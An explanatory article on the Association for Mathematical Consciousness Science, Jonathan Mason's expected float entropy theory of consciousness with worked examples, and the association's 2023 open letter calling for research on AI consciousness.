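# Jonathan Mason and the Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science

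## The association, its conferences and Mason's place in it

The Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science (AMCS) is an international body of scientists and philosophers who use mathematics to study consciousness. Its constitution dates from 8 January 2021. It runs the Models of Consciousness conference series with host universities. In 2023 it entered the debate on AI policy with an open letter and a submission to the United Nations. Jonathan Mason, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, worked on the conferences before the association existed and later served as vice chair of its board. He also has his own mathematical theory of consciousness.

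Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as the pain a person feels when the brain processes signals from an aching tooth. Philosophers call the question of how such processing relates to the feeling the hard problem of consciousness, and a growing number of researchers expect mathematics to help with it. They call their field mathematical consciousness science, meaning the use of mathematical models and methods in the scientific study of consciousness. In *Bamberg Mathematical Consciousness Science Initiative (BAMΞ)*, the University of Bamberg compares the field's place within consciousness science to that of theoretical physics within physics.

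Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his collaborators developed, illustrates the use of mathematics in consciousness science. Its central algorithm takes a physical system in a given state, works out how far the causal relations inside the system form an integrated whole, and from that derives how intense the system's experience is and what the experience is like. Because the theory is stated in formulae, other people can find fault with them, as two speakers did at the first Models of Consciousness conference. Their abstracts are in the programme booklet, OMCAN's *Models of Consciousness* (2019). Adam Barrett of the University of Sussex argued that Phi, the theory's measure of integrated information, is not well defined, and that the theory's axioms do not single out one such measure. He would reject the strong version of IIT and keep a weak one,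 on which the brain activity behind consciousness must reflect two features of experience: each conscious moment is one of a vast range of possible moments, and each comes as a coherent whole. Sean Tull, then at Oxford, tried to repair the theory instead. He treated IIT as one case of a general scheme that maps a theory of physics onto a theory of experience, and showed that classical physics gives the usual IIT while quantum physics gives a quantum version that others had already proposed.

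Expressing a theory in mathematics does not make it testable. The Oxford Mathematics of Consciousness and Applications Network (OMCAN), the research network to which Mason belongs, acknowledged this when it listed ten open challenges for a one-day workshop in July 2023. One of the ten, in OMCAN's *Mathematics of Consciousness Workshop*, is to get theories of consciousness to make falsifiable predictions, or at least to build a framework for weighing evidence between them.

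### How the association arose

At Oxford, Mason is based at the Mathematical Institute. OMCAN's page lists him as its "network champion" and the mathematician Kobi (Yakov) Kremnitzer as principal investigator. The network started with seed funding from the university's Mathematical, Physical and Life Sciences Division. Its purpose is to help researchers across Oxford share work on consciousness and find funding for joint projects.

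The association and its later conferences grew out of a conference that the Mathematical Institute hosted in September 2019. Johannes Kleiner, then a physicist at the Leibniz University of Hannover, explained the reasons for it in his invitation, *Conference Models of Consciousness, Mathematical Institute, University of Oxford*. He wrote that mathematicians and physicists had been interested in consciousness for some time but had worked largely in isolation and outside the academic mainstream. The conference's scientific goal was to uncover the formal structures beneath existing theories, so that researchers could compare the theories, generalise them and design experiments to test them. Its social goal was to create a network of researchers, which Kleiner called a milestone of the project. Mason was on the conference team with Kleiner, Kremnitzer, the physicist Ian Durham, the doctoral student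 Robin Lorenz and the philosopher Robert Prentner. The advisory board particularly thanked Kleiner for leading the work.

The network took about sixteen months to become an association. In the meantime, OMCAN won a 2020 grant from the Foundational Questions Institute and the Fetzer Franklin Fund towards a centre for mathematical approaches to consciousness at Oxford, and Prentner guest-edited a special issue of the journal *Entropy* under the conference's name, as Prentner's *CV* records. OMCAN dates the founding of the AMCS to 8 January 2021, the date of its constitution, and the public announcement to 14 April. OMCAN's page gives the year of the announcement as 2012, plainly a slip for 2021. In May, Mason joined Kremnitzer and the mathematician Peter Grindrod for OMCAN's *Building a bright future for Mathematical Consciousness Science*, an invitation-only online event on the future of the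 field, which Marcus du Sautoy chaired.

AMCS explains its own origin in two ways. More and more researchers in different countries expected mathematical models to play a significant role in understanding consciousness, and the conferences, workshops, seminar series and journal issues had multiplied to the point where somebody needed to bring them together. It has five goals:

- to connect researchers, in an atmosphere it wants to be cooperative rather than competitive;
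- to support open-minded and non-dogmatic research while insisting on scientific quality and honesty;
- to guide the emerging field towards a shared sense of purpose, which includes helping to settle personal conflicts among its researchers;
- to make the field known to other disciplines and the public, and to help students find their way into it;
- to raise money for all this and for research itself.

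Neither AI nor public policy is on the list. The 2023 policy work fits best under the fourth goal, and perhaps partly under the fifth.

The association describes mathematical approaches as complementary to non-mathematical ones and supportive of them, and it wants to help bridge the gaps between the two. This position makes sense because the field relies on data from outside mathematics. To model the structure of visual experience, for example, a mathematician needs people to report what they see while neuroscientists record their brain activity.

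### Founders, officers and members

Accounts of who founded the AMCS differ. James Myers credits Lenore Blum alone in *Science Probes the Frontiers of Quantum and Mathematical Consciousness*, an article for *The Quantum Record* that cites a January 2024 magazine story and so is no older than that. Blum is a computer scientist, an emerita professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a former vice president of the American Mathematical Society. Neither the association nor OMCAN names a founder in its account of the association's history. Myers also quotes the association's website as saying that it "grew out of an informal community of researchers" who had been running conferences and seminars for several years, which is hard to reconcile with a single founder. Blum was not on the 2019 conference team. Prentner was, and he says he has been involved with the association since its inception.

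Her biography in World Science Festival's *Lenore Blum* more carefully describes her as "Inaugural and current President", and Myers may have called her a founder because she was the first president. The documents suggest that a group, several of whom had organised the Oxford meeting, founded the association with Blum as its first president. It is harder to say how much each of them, including Mason, contributed. Mason was central to the community from which the association grew, but that does not show that he founded it.

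The presidency and the chair of the board are separate offices. Blum opened the Stanford conference as president in September 2022. The signatures on AMCS's open letter of 26 April 2023, *The Responsible Development of AI Agenda Needs to Include Consciousness Research*, provide the fullest list of officers, with Blum as president, Kleiner as board chair, Mason as board vice chair, and Lorenz, by then at the quantum computing company Quantinuum, as treasurer. Five months later the president, the chair and the vice chair sent the submission to the United Nations. Blum's World Science Festival biography, which includes her appearances there in June and September 2024, still lists her as president.

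Mason was vice chair in 2023, the year of both policy documents, but his post since then is less certain. The conference announcements of 2025 and 2026 list him among the organisers but don't give anyone's post in the association, so they don't indicate whether he is still vice chair. Kleiner's later biography, Pari Center's *Johannes Kleiner*, lists Kleiner as serving on the board without giving his position. None of these sources describes Mason as president.

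The membership is small. Myers puts it at over 150 researchers, a figure from 2024 at the earliest.

### From Oxford to Copenhagen

The first conference ran from 9 to 12 September 2019 under the subtitle "A conference on formal approaches to the mind-matter relation". Mason gave one of its 37 talks, an hour-long invited talk on the second day. The physicist Roger Penrose spoke about AI, though it was not yet a conference theme. He used examples from chess and mathematics to argue that conscious understanding is essentially different from computation. He thinks consciousness arises from a physical process that no computation can reproduce, the collapse of the quantum wave function under the influence of gravity. If he is right, a conventional computer will never be conscious, however capable it becomes.

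Blum, by contrast, draws on theoretical computer science and neuroscience to work towards a design for a conscious AI. So the association's first president and the best-known speaker at its founding conference disagree on whether a conscious computer is possible. When the AMCS later commented on AI, its officers could agree that this question was open and needed research, but could hardly have agreed on much more.

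The second conference took place online in September 2021. Mason led the organisation of the third, held at Stanford University from 5 to 9 September 2022. In the programme booklet, OMCAN's *Models of Consciousness 2022* (2022), the advisory board thanked all the organisers and gave "particular thanks to Dr Mason", much as its predecessor had thanked Kleiner three years earlier. The conference's subtitle had changed to "A conference on mathematical approaches in the scientific study of consciousness", which was closer to the association's own name. The programme had grown to 46 talks, and Tononi gave the keynote.

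The Stanford meeting was also the first with a session on AI, held in the main hall on the Thursday morning. Ryota Kanai, of the Japanese company Araya, gave the invited talk, followed by Arthur Juliani, Joscha Bach and Ruairidh Battleday. Three further talks ran in a second room at the same time. The organisers had invited a few guests from foundations and Silicon Valley that day, who could attend the AI session in the morning. The afternoon opened with a talk by Mason, and the guests had a private introduction to mathematical consciousness science, then a showcase talk by Grindrod and drinks with the participants. The guest programme looks very much like an effort towards the fifth goal, fundraising, and AI was evidently one of the things the organisers thought would interest people with money. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three months later, so the association's interest in AI predated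 the excitement that followed.

The series returned to Oxford for its fourth meeting, which AMCS's *Models of Consciousness Conference* announced for 4 to 8 September 2023, at OMCAN's invitation. The Oxford Mathematical Institute (2023) named Mason, Penrose, du Sautoy, Kremnitzer and Grindrod among the participants from the institute. Its short report on the event shows how far the emphasis had shifted towards AI. The report begins with the big technology companies' declared goal of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across the whole range of mental work, and concludes that science urgently needs to find the boundaries between conscious and unconscious systems. The submission to the United Nations, sent on 28 September, makes the same demand in nearly the same words. OMCAN had also included "Next Generation AI" among the ten challenges of its July workshop,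 but there the aim was to see whether the mechanisms of consciousness might improve AI, particularly deep learning.

(The Stanford and Oxford meetings also account for one clause of the constitution that has had a visible effect. Under subsection 21.2, an environmental commitment, participants paid a levy with their registration fees to offset carbon emissions. AMCS reports €5,700 for 247.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide after Stanford and €5,117 for 222.4 tonnes after Oxford.)

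AI became a core theme at the fifth conference, after taking up one morning two years earlier. The University of Bamberg hosted the conference from 30 September to 4 October 2024, in collaboration with a centre for philosophy and AI research and a project on minimal phenomenal experience, meaning consciousness in its simplest forms. The university's record, *Models of Consciousness 5*, lists "Consciousness of Artificial Intelligence" first among three core themes, ahead of the mathematical structure of experience.

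The sixth conference in the series took place at Hokkaido University in Sapporo, Japan, from 30 September to 4 October 2025. Mason was one of eight people on the organising committee, according to PhilEvents' *Models of Consciousness 6* (2025), and Blum sat on the scientific advisory board. Prentner was the main organiser this time. Prentner (2025) writes in *reflections on Models of Consciousness 6* that the team had expected about forty researchers and that nearly a hundred came. They heard 56 talks, not counting lightning talks and a mini-session on quantum cognition and Buddhism. Research on artificial consciousness was again one of three themes, along with the philosophy of consciousness and quantum approaches.

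Prentner hosted the meeting, so his warm account of it needs some discounting. His account of the AI discussions is more useful because it does not flatter the field. He calls the AI question "urgent and unavoidable", but reports that even the experts in the room were divided, that no single test for consciousness in a machine would be enough, and that some participants thought public talk of conscious AI had run ahead of the science. The participants agreed only that AI systems should have architectures that outsiders can inspect and that developers should be prudent. One question they voted to discuss was whether biology is necessary for consciousness, which is roughly where Penrose and Blum would disagree. Another was whether mathematical formalism is indispensable or a distraction when studying experience from the first person. The association's founding premise was therefore still open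 to debate six conferences in, as the second of its five goals would require.

The AMCS has also worked on AI outside its own conference series. According to a speaker's biography published by the Lifeboat Foundation, it collaborated on a workshop about the philosophy and implementation of machine consciousness at AGI-25, a 2025 conference on artificial general intelligence.

The association scheduled its seventh conference for 12 to 16 October 2026 at the University of Copenhagen, where the hosts included the Centre for the Philosophy of AI and the computer science department. AMCS's *Models of Consciousness 2026* (2026) lists four core themes, including "AI, LLMs, and consciousness science". LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the theme is narrower than those of the two previous years and closer to products that people use. DGPhil's *Models of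 Consciousness conference (MoC7) 2026* (2026) lists Mason on the organising committee again, now as one of eleven members, and Blum again on the advisory board. The organisers wanted participants to work together towards a consensus on methods and concepts, and took the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics as their inspiration. The choice is slightly odd, because physicists still disagree about that interpretation a century later, but the field has reason to seek consensus because it has not yet agreed on a test for consciousness.

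## Mason's mathematical model of consciousness

Mason published the first version of his own theory, expected float entropy (EFE) minimisation, in 2012, about eight years before the association had a constitution. The theory tries to explain why blue looks more like turquoise than like red, when the brain has only patterns of activity in its cells and none of those patterns is blue. Mason thinks the likeness comes from the states that a brain, after years of learning from the senses, enters far more often than others. These typical states fit some relations among colours, and among points in the field of view, much better than they fit others. He proposes that people experience the relations that fit best.

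A mathematical model of consciousness is a rule that takes a description of a physical system and returns a description of experience. Mason's theory is a fairly typical example, and its description of experience is a pair of tables showing how closely things are related.

### From compact discs to degrees of likeness

In *Consciousness and the structuring property of typical data*, Mason (2012) explained the idea with a library of compact discs. Suppose every disc stores its bits in the same places, but nobody knows the order in which a player should read them. A single disc is almost meaningless, because one order might produce Beethoven and another Mozart or noise. But very few orders would turn every disc in a large library into structured sound, so the library narrows down the possible players. The brain's typical states correspond to the library, and the relations correspond to the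 player.

The primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, shows why vision needs an account of this kind. The map from the retina to this area is roughly logarithmic, which distorts the picture, and the two halves of each retina send signals to different sides of the brain. Yet people see one seamless scene. The layout of the cells therefore can't explain the layout of what people see, but the statistics of the cells' activity might. Most scenes have few sharp edges, so two cells that serve neighbouring points in the field of view will usually be in the same state, wherever they are in the brain.

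Mason tried this on 105 photographs of everyday scenes, recording the brightness of each at the 25 points of a grid. With suitable spacing and number of brightness classes, he recovered something close to the grid from the statistics. At this stage two points were either related or unrelated. This is enough for neighbours on a grid but too coarse for colours, which can be somewhat alike.

### The definitions

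In *Quasi-Conscious Multivariate Systems*, Mason (2015) let relations come in degrees, and his later papers keep the definitions he gave there. A system is a finite set $S$ of nodes, which in a brain might be neurons or groups of neurons. Each node has a value, such as a firing rate, from a finite set $V$. A state $S_i$ assigns a value $f_i(a)$ to each node $a$. The set of all conceivable states, $\Omega_{S,V}$, has $m^n$ members for $n$ nodes and $m$ values. The system enters these states with probabilities $P$, which Mason estimates from a sample $T$ of observed states that he calls the typical data.

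The relation $U$ gives the likeness of any two values, and the relation $R$ gives the closeness of any two nodes. Both run from 0 to 1, everything has a relation of 1 to itself, and the order of a pair makes no difference. Given $U$, each state also produces a table of closeness of its own:

$$R\{U,S_i\}(a,b) := U(f_i(a),f_i(b))$$

Nodes $a$ and $b$ count as close in that state if $U$ rates their current values as alike. Mason measures the misfit between this table and $R$ by adding up the differences entry by entry. His symbol for the total is $d(R,R\{U,S_i\})$, shortened below to $\delta_i$. The float entropy of the state is then

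$$\mathrm{fe}(R,U,S_i) := \log_2\#\{S_j : \delta_j \le \delta_i\}$$

where # means the number of members of a set and $S_j$ runs over all conceivable states. To find it, one counts the states that fit $R$ at least as well as $S_i$ does and takes the logarithm to base 2. The result, in bits, is roughly the further information needed to pick out the state once the relations are known. Expected float entropy averages it over the system's own probabilities:

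$$\mathrm{efe}(R,U,P) := \sum_{S_i\in\Omega_{S,V}} P(S_i)\,\mathrm{fe}(R,U,S_i)$$

The theory selects the $U$ and $R$ that minimize this average. The minimum is a property of the system, much as a population has an average height even if nobody has measured it. Mason doesn't suppose that the brain performs the calculation.

A system of three nodes is small enough to work through by hand. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ take the values 0 or 1, and suppose that $a$ always equals $b$ while $c$ varies freely. Four of the eight conceivable states occur (000, 111, 001 and 110), and they are equally likely. Let $U$ be 1 for equal values and 0 for different ones, and add the misfit over the three pairs. (Mason's formula counts each pair twice, which doubles every misfit but leaves the float entropy unchanged.)

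The next choice sets $R(a,b)=1$ and the other two pairs to 1/2. In each state that occurs, $a$ and $b$ match perfectly and the other pairs are each off by 1/2, so the misfit is 1. The misfit is 2 in each state that never occurs, so four states fit at least as well as any typical one, which gives $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. The table compares this choice with three others.

| $R(a,b)$ | $R(a,c)$ | $R(b,c)$ | Bits for 000 and 111 | Bits for 001 and 110 | Expected float entropy |
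|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

Tying $a$ to $c$ instead of to $b$ raises the figure by half a bit, because two of the typical states now fit as badly as any state can. Treating all pairs alike gives the highest figure, since every state then fits equally well and the relations don't help tell them apart. Raising the two values of 0.5 to 0.6 breaks the tie between the typical states and lowers the figure to 1.5. No choice of $U$ and $R$ goes lower in this example, because a state and its opposite, with every 0 and 1 swapped, always fit equally well. Using 0.4 instead of 0.6 also gives 1.5, so the minimum doesn't determine the exact values, but every choice that reaches 1.5 makes $a$ and $b$ the closest pair. Mason means this kind of looseness when he writes that a system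 defines its relations "up to a certain resolution".

The same reasoning applies to colour. If neighbouring points in typical scenes are often blue and turquoise but seldom blue and red, relations that put blue nearer to turquoise should fit the typical states better. The similarity of colours and the closeness of points depend on each other, so the theory has to determine both at once. The abstract of Mason's 2019 Oxford conference talk, *Expected Float Entropy Minimisation*, describes this in terms of topology, the mathematics of continuity. The aim is to find structures on nodes and values that make the typical states nearly continuous without making arbitrary improbable states continuous too.

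### What the computed examples found

Mason had no recordings of brain states, so he used photographs instead. For his main 2015 example, he reduced 200 photographs to four shades of grey and read five pixels from each. His search program started with every relation set to one half, so it had no initial information about which pixels were neighbours or how the shades were ordered, but it recovered both. Every pair of neighbouring pixels scored above 0.9, and all other pairs scored below 0.9. Adjacent shades scored between 0.31 and 0.41, while black and white scored 0.004.

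The expected float entropy of this solution was 4.92 bits, which is 4.26 bits below the average for relations chosen at random. When Mason replaced the photographs with random states, the best solution was only 0.62 bits below the average, and a second random sample led to very different relations. He treats a large gap as the sign that a system determines its relations. A large gap appears as a long left tail on a histogram of expected float entropy for randomly chosen relations.

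The colour example is weaker, although it bears most directly on Mason's question. He took 600 photographs and set the blue in them to zero, leaving nine colours made of red and green. The system was too large for his search program, so he guessed relations and compared the results. An obvious guess gave 7.98 bits. A better one, which made pure red very distinct from pure green, gave 7.29, and Mason acknowledged that the true minimum might look somewhat different. His computed examples from 2019 and 2021 used greys again, so none of them tests the case of blue, turquoise and red.

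Mason (2019), in *From Learning to Consciousness*, asked how much information such relations carry. He deleted four of nine pixels from each of 200 test photographs and filled the gaps with whichever shades gave the lowest float entropy. On average this restored 2.65 of the four pixels correctly, against 1.4 for always choosing a pixel's most common shade and 1 for guessing. A neural network did better, with 8.13 of all nine pixels correct against 7.65 for Mason's method. The comparison isn't quite fair to either method, because the network's score included photographs on which it had trained, while Mason had computed relations for only five pixels and extended them to nine by symmetry, which built in some knowledge of the grid by hand. Still, the relations plainly capture structure in the pictures, though the test can't show whether anyone experiences that structure.

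### Model unity

A person sees one visual field, while two people looking at the same view have two separate experiences. In *Model Unity and the Unity of Consciousness*, Mason (2021) tries to capture this difference by asking whether one pair of relations should cover a whole system or whether each part should have its own. For every way of dividing the system into parts, he adds up the minimum expected float entropies of the parts and subtracts the minimum for the whole. The smallest result across all divisions is $M(P)$. The system has model unity if $M(P)\ge 0$, meaning that no division gives a lower total than a single model of the whole system.

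He computed four cases, each with six pixels and four greys:

- Six pixels from the same photograph gave 0.441, so they have model unity. Mason compares them to part of one person's visual cortex.
- Two independent sets of three pixels, which he named Alice and Bob, gave −0.545. The best division separated Alice from Bob.
- Three pixels from one photograph paired with three from another gave −0.592, and again the two halves came apart. Mason suggests this could describe parts of one brain whose activity lacks regularity across them, and that attention might bring such parts together.
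- The same data with the greys scrambled in one half gave −1.170. He likens this to one person's visual and auditory cortex.

All four results agree with intuition, as Mason notes, but the last is a problem for the theory. Sight and hearing in one person come out further from unity than two separate people do, yet a person sees and hears as part of one experience. Mason replies that these relations are only primary, and that a brain also has higher ones, such as those between objects and sounds, which may restore unity. He adds that there is little work on the higher relations. Until there is more, a negative $M(P)$ can't be used to distinguish two people from one person who sees and hears.

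### Which systems have experience

Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT), by contrast, starts with axioms about experience and infers what a physical system must be like to have it. To measure integration in a small mechanism, one calculates how much information its present state gives about its previous state, then repeats the calculation with connections cut. The information lost under the least damaging cut measures how far the mechanism is more than a collection of parts. The same calculation is done for its future state, and the smaller of the two results is the mechanism's integrated information. If this is zero, the mechanism contributes nothing to consciousness.

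Mason's formulae contain probabilities but no causes. He thinks Tononi's axioms leave out an obvious feature of experience, which is that it is full of relations. In 2016 the Oxford Mathematical Institute called IIT "ill-suited for determining relational content" because the theory's early development had focused on the level of consciousness. Mason was milder, acknowledging that IIT represents each experience as a shape in an abstract space, with similar shapes for similar experiences. He thought the two theories might prove compatible in some areas.

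IIT and Mason's model both conclude that a digital camera's sensor has no unified experience, but for different reasons. On IIT, the sensor lacks unified experience because its million photodiodes work independently, so cutting them apart would change nothing. Mason argues that each photodiode merely follows its input, and that if the chip has a probability distribution of its own at all, it is uniform and therefore yields no stable relations.

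But a camera pointed at the world does not produce uniformly distributed states. The statistics of Mason's own camera photographs were biased enough to recover the grid and the order of the greys. To avoid concluding that the camera's chip is conscious, he has to attribute the bias to the scenes rather than the chip. On his account, a distribution counts only if it is inherent to the system, and he admits that he can't yet say when it is. A stack of compact discs or a television does not seem to qualify, whereas a highly connected brain, which settles into familiar states because of what it has learned, does. He suggests that a high value of IIT's measure might distinguish the systems that qualify.

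So the theory offers at most a necessary condition for consciousness. Mason accepts this, but says it can still serve as a theory of the content of experience where consciousness is present. This weaker claim is reasonable, but it means that EFE minimisation alone can't establish whether an animal or a machine is conscious.

### What evidence could count against it

Even as a theory of content, Mason's theory covers only relations. Suppose that Alice sees the inverse of the colours Bob sees, and that the swap preserves every likeness between colours. They would agree about which colours are alike and use the same words for them, and the theory would assign them the same relations. Mason therefore claims to explain content only "up to relationship isomorphism", meaning up to a one-to-one matching that preserves all the relations. His theory could explain why blue is closer to turquoise than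 to red, but not why blue looks the way it does. In 2012 he had already listed the experience of red among his unanswered questions. He later suggested that Alice's brain might give rise to several versions of her consciousness, each with different colours and unaware of the others. No observation could therefore confirm this.

The relational part is easier to test. Mason proposes scanning the visual cortex, treating each small volume of the scan as a node, and computing the relations between nodes. If he is right, these relations should reproduce the geometry that people see, even though the cortex distorts it. He also expects regions that handle highly compressed information to contribute less to consciousness, because compression makes their states closer to random.

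A failure would be hard to interpret, though. Scans measure blood flow at limited resolution, not the states of neurons, and Mason does not know whether the right nodes are single neurons or groups of them. A defender could blame the scanner, the choice of nodes, or missing higher relations. A hundred nodes with four values each have about $10^{60}$ conceivable states, so any test on a brain would also need approximations. A test would seriously challenge the theory only if researchers fixed the nodes and the method in advance and then found strong, stable relations that contradicted what people see.

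Mason's theory can also be checked against judgements of similarity, which psychologists have long measured for colours. Kleiner (2024), in *Mathematical Approaches in the Scientific Study of Consciousness*, counts it among only three theories that give experience a mathematical structure, along with IIT and higher-order thought theories. He writes that none of the three yet accounts for the structure found in similarity experiments.

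### Thirty-nine theories and counting

Mason also compiled a list of his competitors. Kleiner draws on it for his figure of at least 39 scientific theories of consciousness in journals related to the field, and suspects there are many more elsewhere. Scientific American's *Your guide to 29 wildly different theories of consciousness* reports a separate count, based on articles published in English or Italian between 2007 and 2017.

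Kleiner argues that there are so many theories of consciousness because almost nothing constrains a new one. Anyone can pick a property of the brain, conjecture how it relates to experience and publish. Physicists learned how to build a theory from Newtonian mechanics, but consciousness science has no equivalent. He doesn't assume that mathematics is the solution, because most existing theories don't use it, the field makes progress anyway, and too much precision too early can hold back a research programme.

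Mason thinks mathematics can help the study of consciousness in several ways. A mathematical theory can represent the relations within an experience as well as its separate qualities, so it has more to explain and more ways to be wrong. It can also bring rival ideas into one framework, as Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum try to do with their Conscious Turing Machine, a model from theoretical computer science. And mathematics is probably the only language general enough for a theory that covers any system, whether a brain, a hurricane or a computer. Some researchers argue that a theory of consciousness need not be that general, since nobody expects a theory of human memory to hold for computers.

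Researchers can also use mathematics to show what any acceptable theory must do. They test theories mainly through what people report, so Kleiner argues that a theory has to explain why reports reflect experience. Otherwise one could, in principle, replace the part of the brain responsible for consciousness under the theory with something that behaves identically. The predicted experience would then change while the report stayed the same, so the report could no longer count as evidence for the theory. According to Kleiner, virtually every existing theory fails this requirement. Mason's appears to fail it too, since he derives relations from the brain's states but does not explain how those relations affect what a person says.

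To meet the requirement, a theory must at least let consciousness affect how the brain's states develop. Kleiner and a colleague combined that condition with assumptions about how manufacturers design computer chips, and proved that present AI systems cannot be conscious. Anyone who doubts the conclusion must reject one of the premises, and Kleiner thinks such a proof is meant partly to draw attention to its premises.

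## The open letter of April 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter called "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The institute asked for a halt to training language models "more powerful than GPT-4", according to Tech Policy Press' *Suffering is Real. AI Consciousness is Not*. Elon Musk and over a thousand other technology leaders and researchers backed the call. On 26 April the AMCS published its own letter, "The Responsible Development of AI Agenda Needs to Include Consciousness Research", which lists the pause letter as its first reference.

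Conscious AI was already a subject of public argument. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said the company's language model LaMDA was conscious, and Google fired him. Less than six months after Lemoine went public, the philosopher David Chalmers gave an invited talk on the question at NeurIPS, a major AI research conference (MIT Technology Review, *Minds of machines*, 2023). The pause letter gave the AMCS an occasion to raise a topic it had included in its own conference programme the year before.

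Mason's name comes third on the letter, as vice chair. AMCS announced the letter and a press release together under the heading "Scientists Call for Acceleration of Consciousness Research to Reinforce Responsible AI Development". Neither the letter nor the announcement credits an author, so it is unclear whether Mason wrote any of the text.

Mason had, however, helped build the network of people who signed it. All six members of the 2019 conference team signed. So did Marcus du Sautoy and Peter Grindrod, who had joined Mason for OMCAN's online event in 2021, and Ryota Kanai and Joscha Bach, who had spoken in the AI session at Stanford.

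### The argument

AMCS begins by saying that the capabilities of new AI systems are growing much faster than people's understanding of them, or of how well they fit human values. Large language models are artificial neural networks, a design inspired by the neurons of the cortex, and AMCS considers it "inevitable" that engineers will soon reproduce aspects of the brain's higher-level architecture as well. AMCS therefore thinks that imagining AI with feelings or even human-level consciousness is no longer science fiction. It adds that current systems already show human psychological traits, including theory of mind, the ability to track what others believe, want and feel.

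Consciousness would matter for two reasons. AMCS expects that it would probably bring new capabilities, beyond anything the developers foresee, and so change what society can do to control AI. It would also give AI moral standing, with legal and political consequences. (Tech Policy Press, criticising a later letter on AI consciousness, contrasts the fear of powerful AI agents behind the pause letter with sympathy for AI that might suffer. The AMCS letter appeals a little to both.)

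The public and its institutions therefore need to know whether AI can become conscious, and how. AMCS believes that the more than 30 existing theories of consciousness already contain important pieces of the answer. But researchers still need tools that they can apply to artificial systems, in particular mathematical models of how consciousness relates to physical systems, along with experimental methods of measuring it. AMCS concludes that consciousness research must speed up.

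AMCS asks "the tech sector, the scientific community and society as a whole" only to take the need for faster research seriously. It takes no position on whether to pause AI development, and it does not call for a law, name a sum of money, set a deadline or say who should pay.

### Press coverage

Zoe Kleinman's report for the BBC, *AI creators must study consciousness, experts warn*, paired the line about science fiction with a qualification: "Most experts agree AI is nowhere near this level of sophistication." She cited no survey, but the remark does not contradict the letter, since AMCS never called any existing system conscious. Fox News' *Experts warn AI creators should study human consciousness in open letter* highlighted the call for mathematical tools. Other outlets went further than AMCS had. The technology site Neowin headlined its story *AI on the brink of consciousness*, with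 a question mark, and HSToday, a news site on homeland security, said human-level consciousness in AI was becoming "increasingly plausible". Neither the BBC nor HSToday quoted Mason or any other AMCS officer.

### Who signed, and why a doubter could

The BBC counted dozens of academics among the signatories, and the list, now closed, has more than 150 names. The best known of the AI researchers is Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. The neuroscientists include Karl Friston of University College London, Anil Seth of the University of Sussex and Liad Mudrik of Tel Aviv University. Susan Schneider, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University, and Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute behind the pause letter, also signed, as did a composer, a lawyer and an employee of Ford. A few signatories worked at AI companies such as Cohere, but none listed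 OpenAI, Google or Microsoft as an employer, although the letter was addressed partly to the technology sector.

Seth explained his signature in an essay for Nautilus in May 2023. He thought conscious AI was far away and might not be possible. He ties consciousness to the drive of living things to stay alive, which a language model lacks. But he acknowledged that he might be wrong, and that on other theories conscious AI could be close or already here. With so little agreement among scientists, people might create conscious AI by accident, and it might suffer without anyone recognising it.

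He also argued that nobody should try to build a conscious machine, and that a proposed international agency for AI should cover artificial consciousness. The AMCS had requested neither. He also worried about machines that merely seem conscious, which the letter does not discuss, because people might trust them too much or care about them at the expense of animals that really do feel.

The letter asks only for research, so Blum, who hopes to design a conscious AI, could sign it alongside Seth. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many serious researchers thought the question was open, but not that they expected conscious AI.

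### Theory of mind in language models

The AMCS's evidence for theory of mind was a paper by the psychologist Michal Kosinski, whose title says that the ability "may have spontaneously emerged" in large language models. Kosinski used false-belief tasks, which psychologists devised for children. In one, a person finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to predict that the person will expect chocolate. In another, somebody moves an object while its owner is out of the room, and the model has to say where the owner will look for it.

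GPT-3.5 got 93% right, about the level of a nine-year-old, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026). For the version he published in 2024, Kosinski used forty new tasks so that no model could have memorised the answers. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote them. GPT-4, though newer and stronger, solved 75% of these tasks, about the level of a six-year-old, so the scores evidently depended a good deal on the test.

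Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, had replied to Kosinski's paper in February 2023, two months before the AMCS letter. He changed the stories slightly so that they no longer involved a false belief. In one, described in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often passed the original task and then failed the altered one, as if it had learned the usual story and not the reasoning. The AMCS cited Kosinski's paper without mentioning this objection.

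Later results were mixed. In 2024 one team found that GPT-4 performed at or above human level on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, while another found that models failed altered tasks and seemed to rely on shallow shortcuts. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that the two sides are mostly answering different questions, one about whether a model gives the answers people give and the other about whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. They draw a comparison with the mirror test, in which an animal or a child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror and reaches for the dot. An engineer could build a robot that passes by raising its arm whenever it detects a red dot, but nobody would conclude that the robot recognised itself.

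Although Ullman is one of the sceptics, the three psychologists accept that altered stories may test general reasoning as well as theory of mind, which makes a failure hard to interpret too. These studies tested GPT-4 and models of its time or earlier, so the models' failures are weak evidence about the much stronger systems of 2026.

The best defence of the AMCS is that it wrote only that AI systems "display" human traits. If "display" refers to behaviour, later work largely supports the claim. But the claim adds little to the case that AI might come to feel, because a system could work out what a person believes without experiencing anything. Seth made a similar point in 2023, calling the evidence "remarkably weak" and arguing that conversation which would require real understanding in a human need not require it in a machine. His complaint that such claims usually rest on snatches of dialogue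 is unfair to Kosinski, who ran controlled tasks, but his wider argument holds. The letter would lose little without its sentence about theory of mind.

### From brain-like design to feeling

The step from architecture to feeling matters more to the argument, and AMCS gives no reason for it. That step depends on something like computational functionalism, the view that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware. Seth has since given several arguments against that view in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*.

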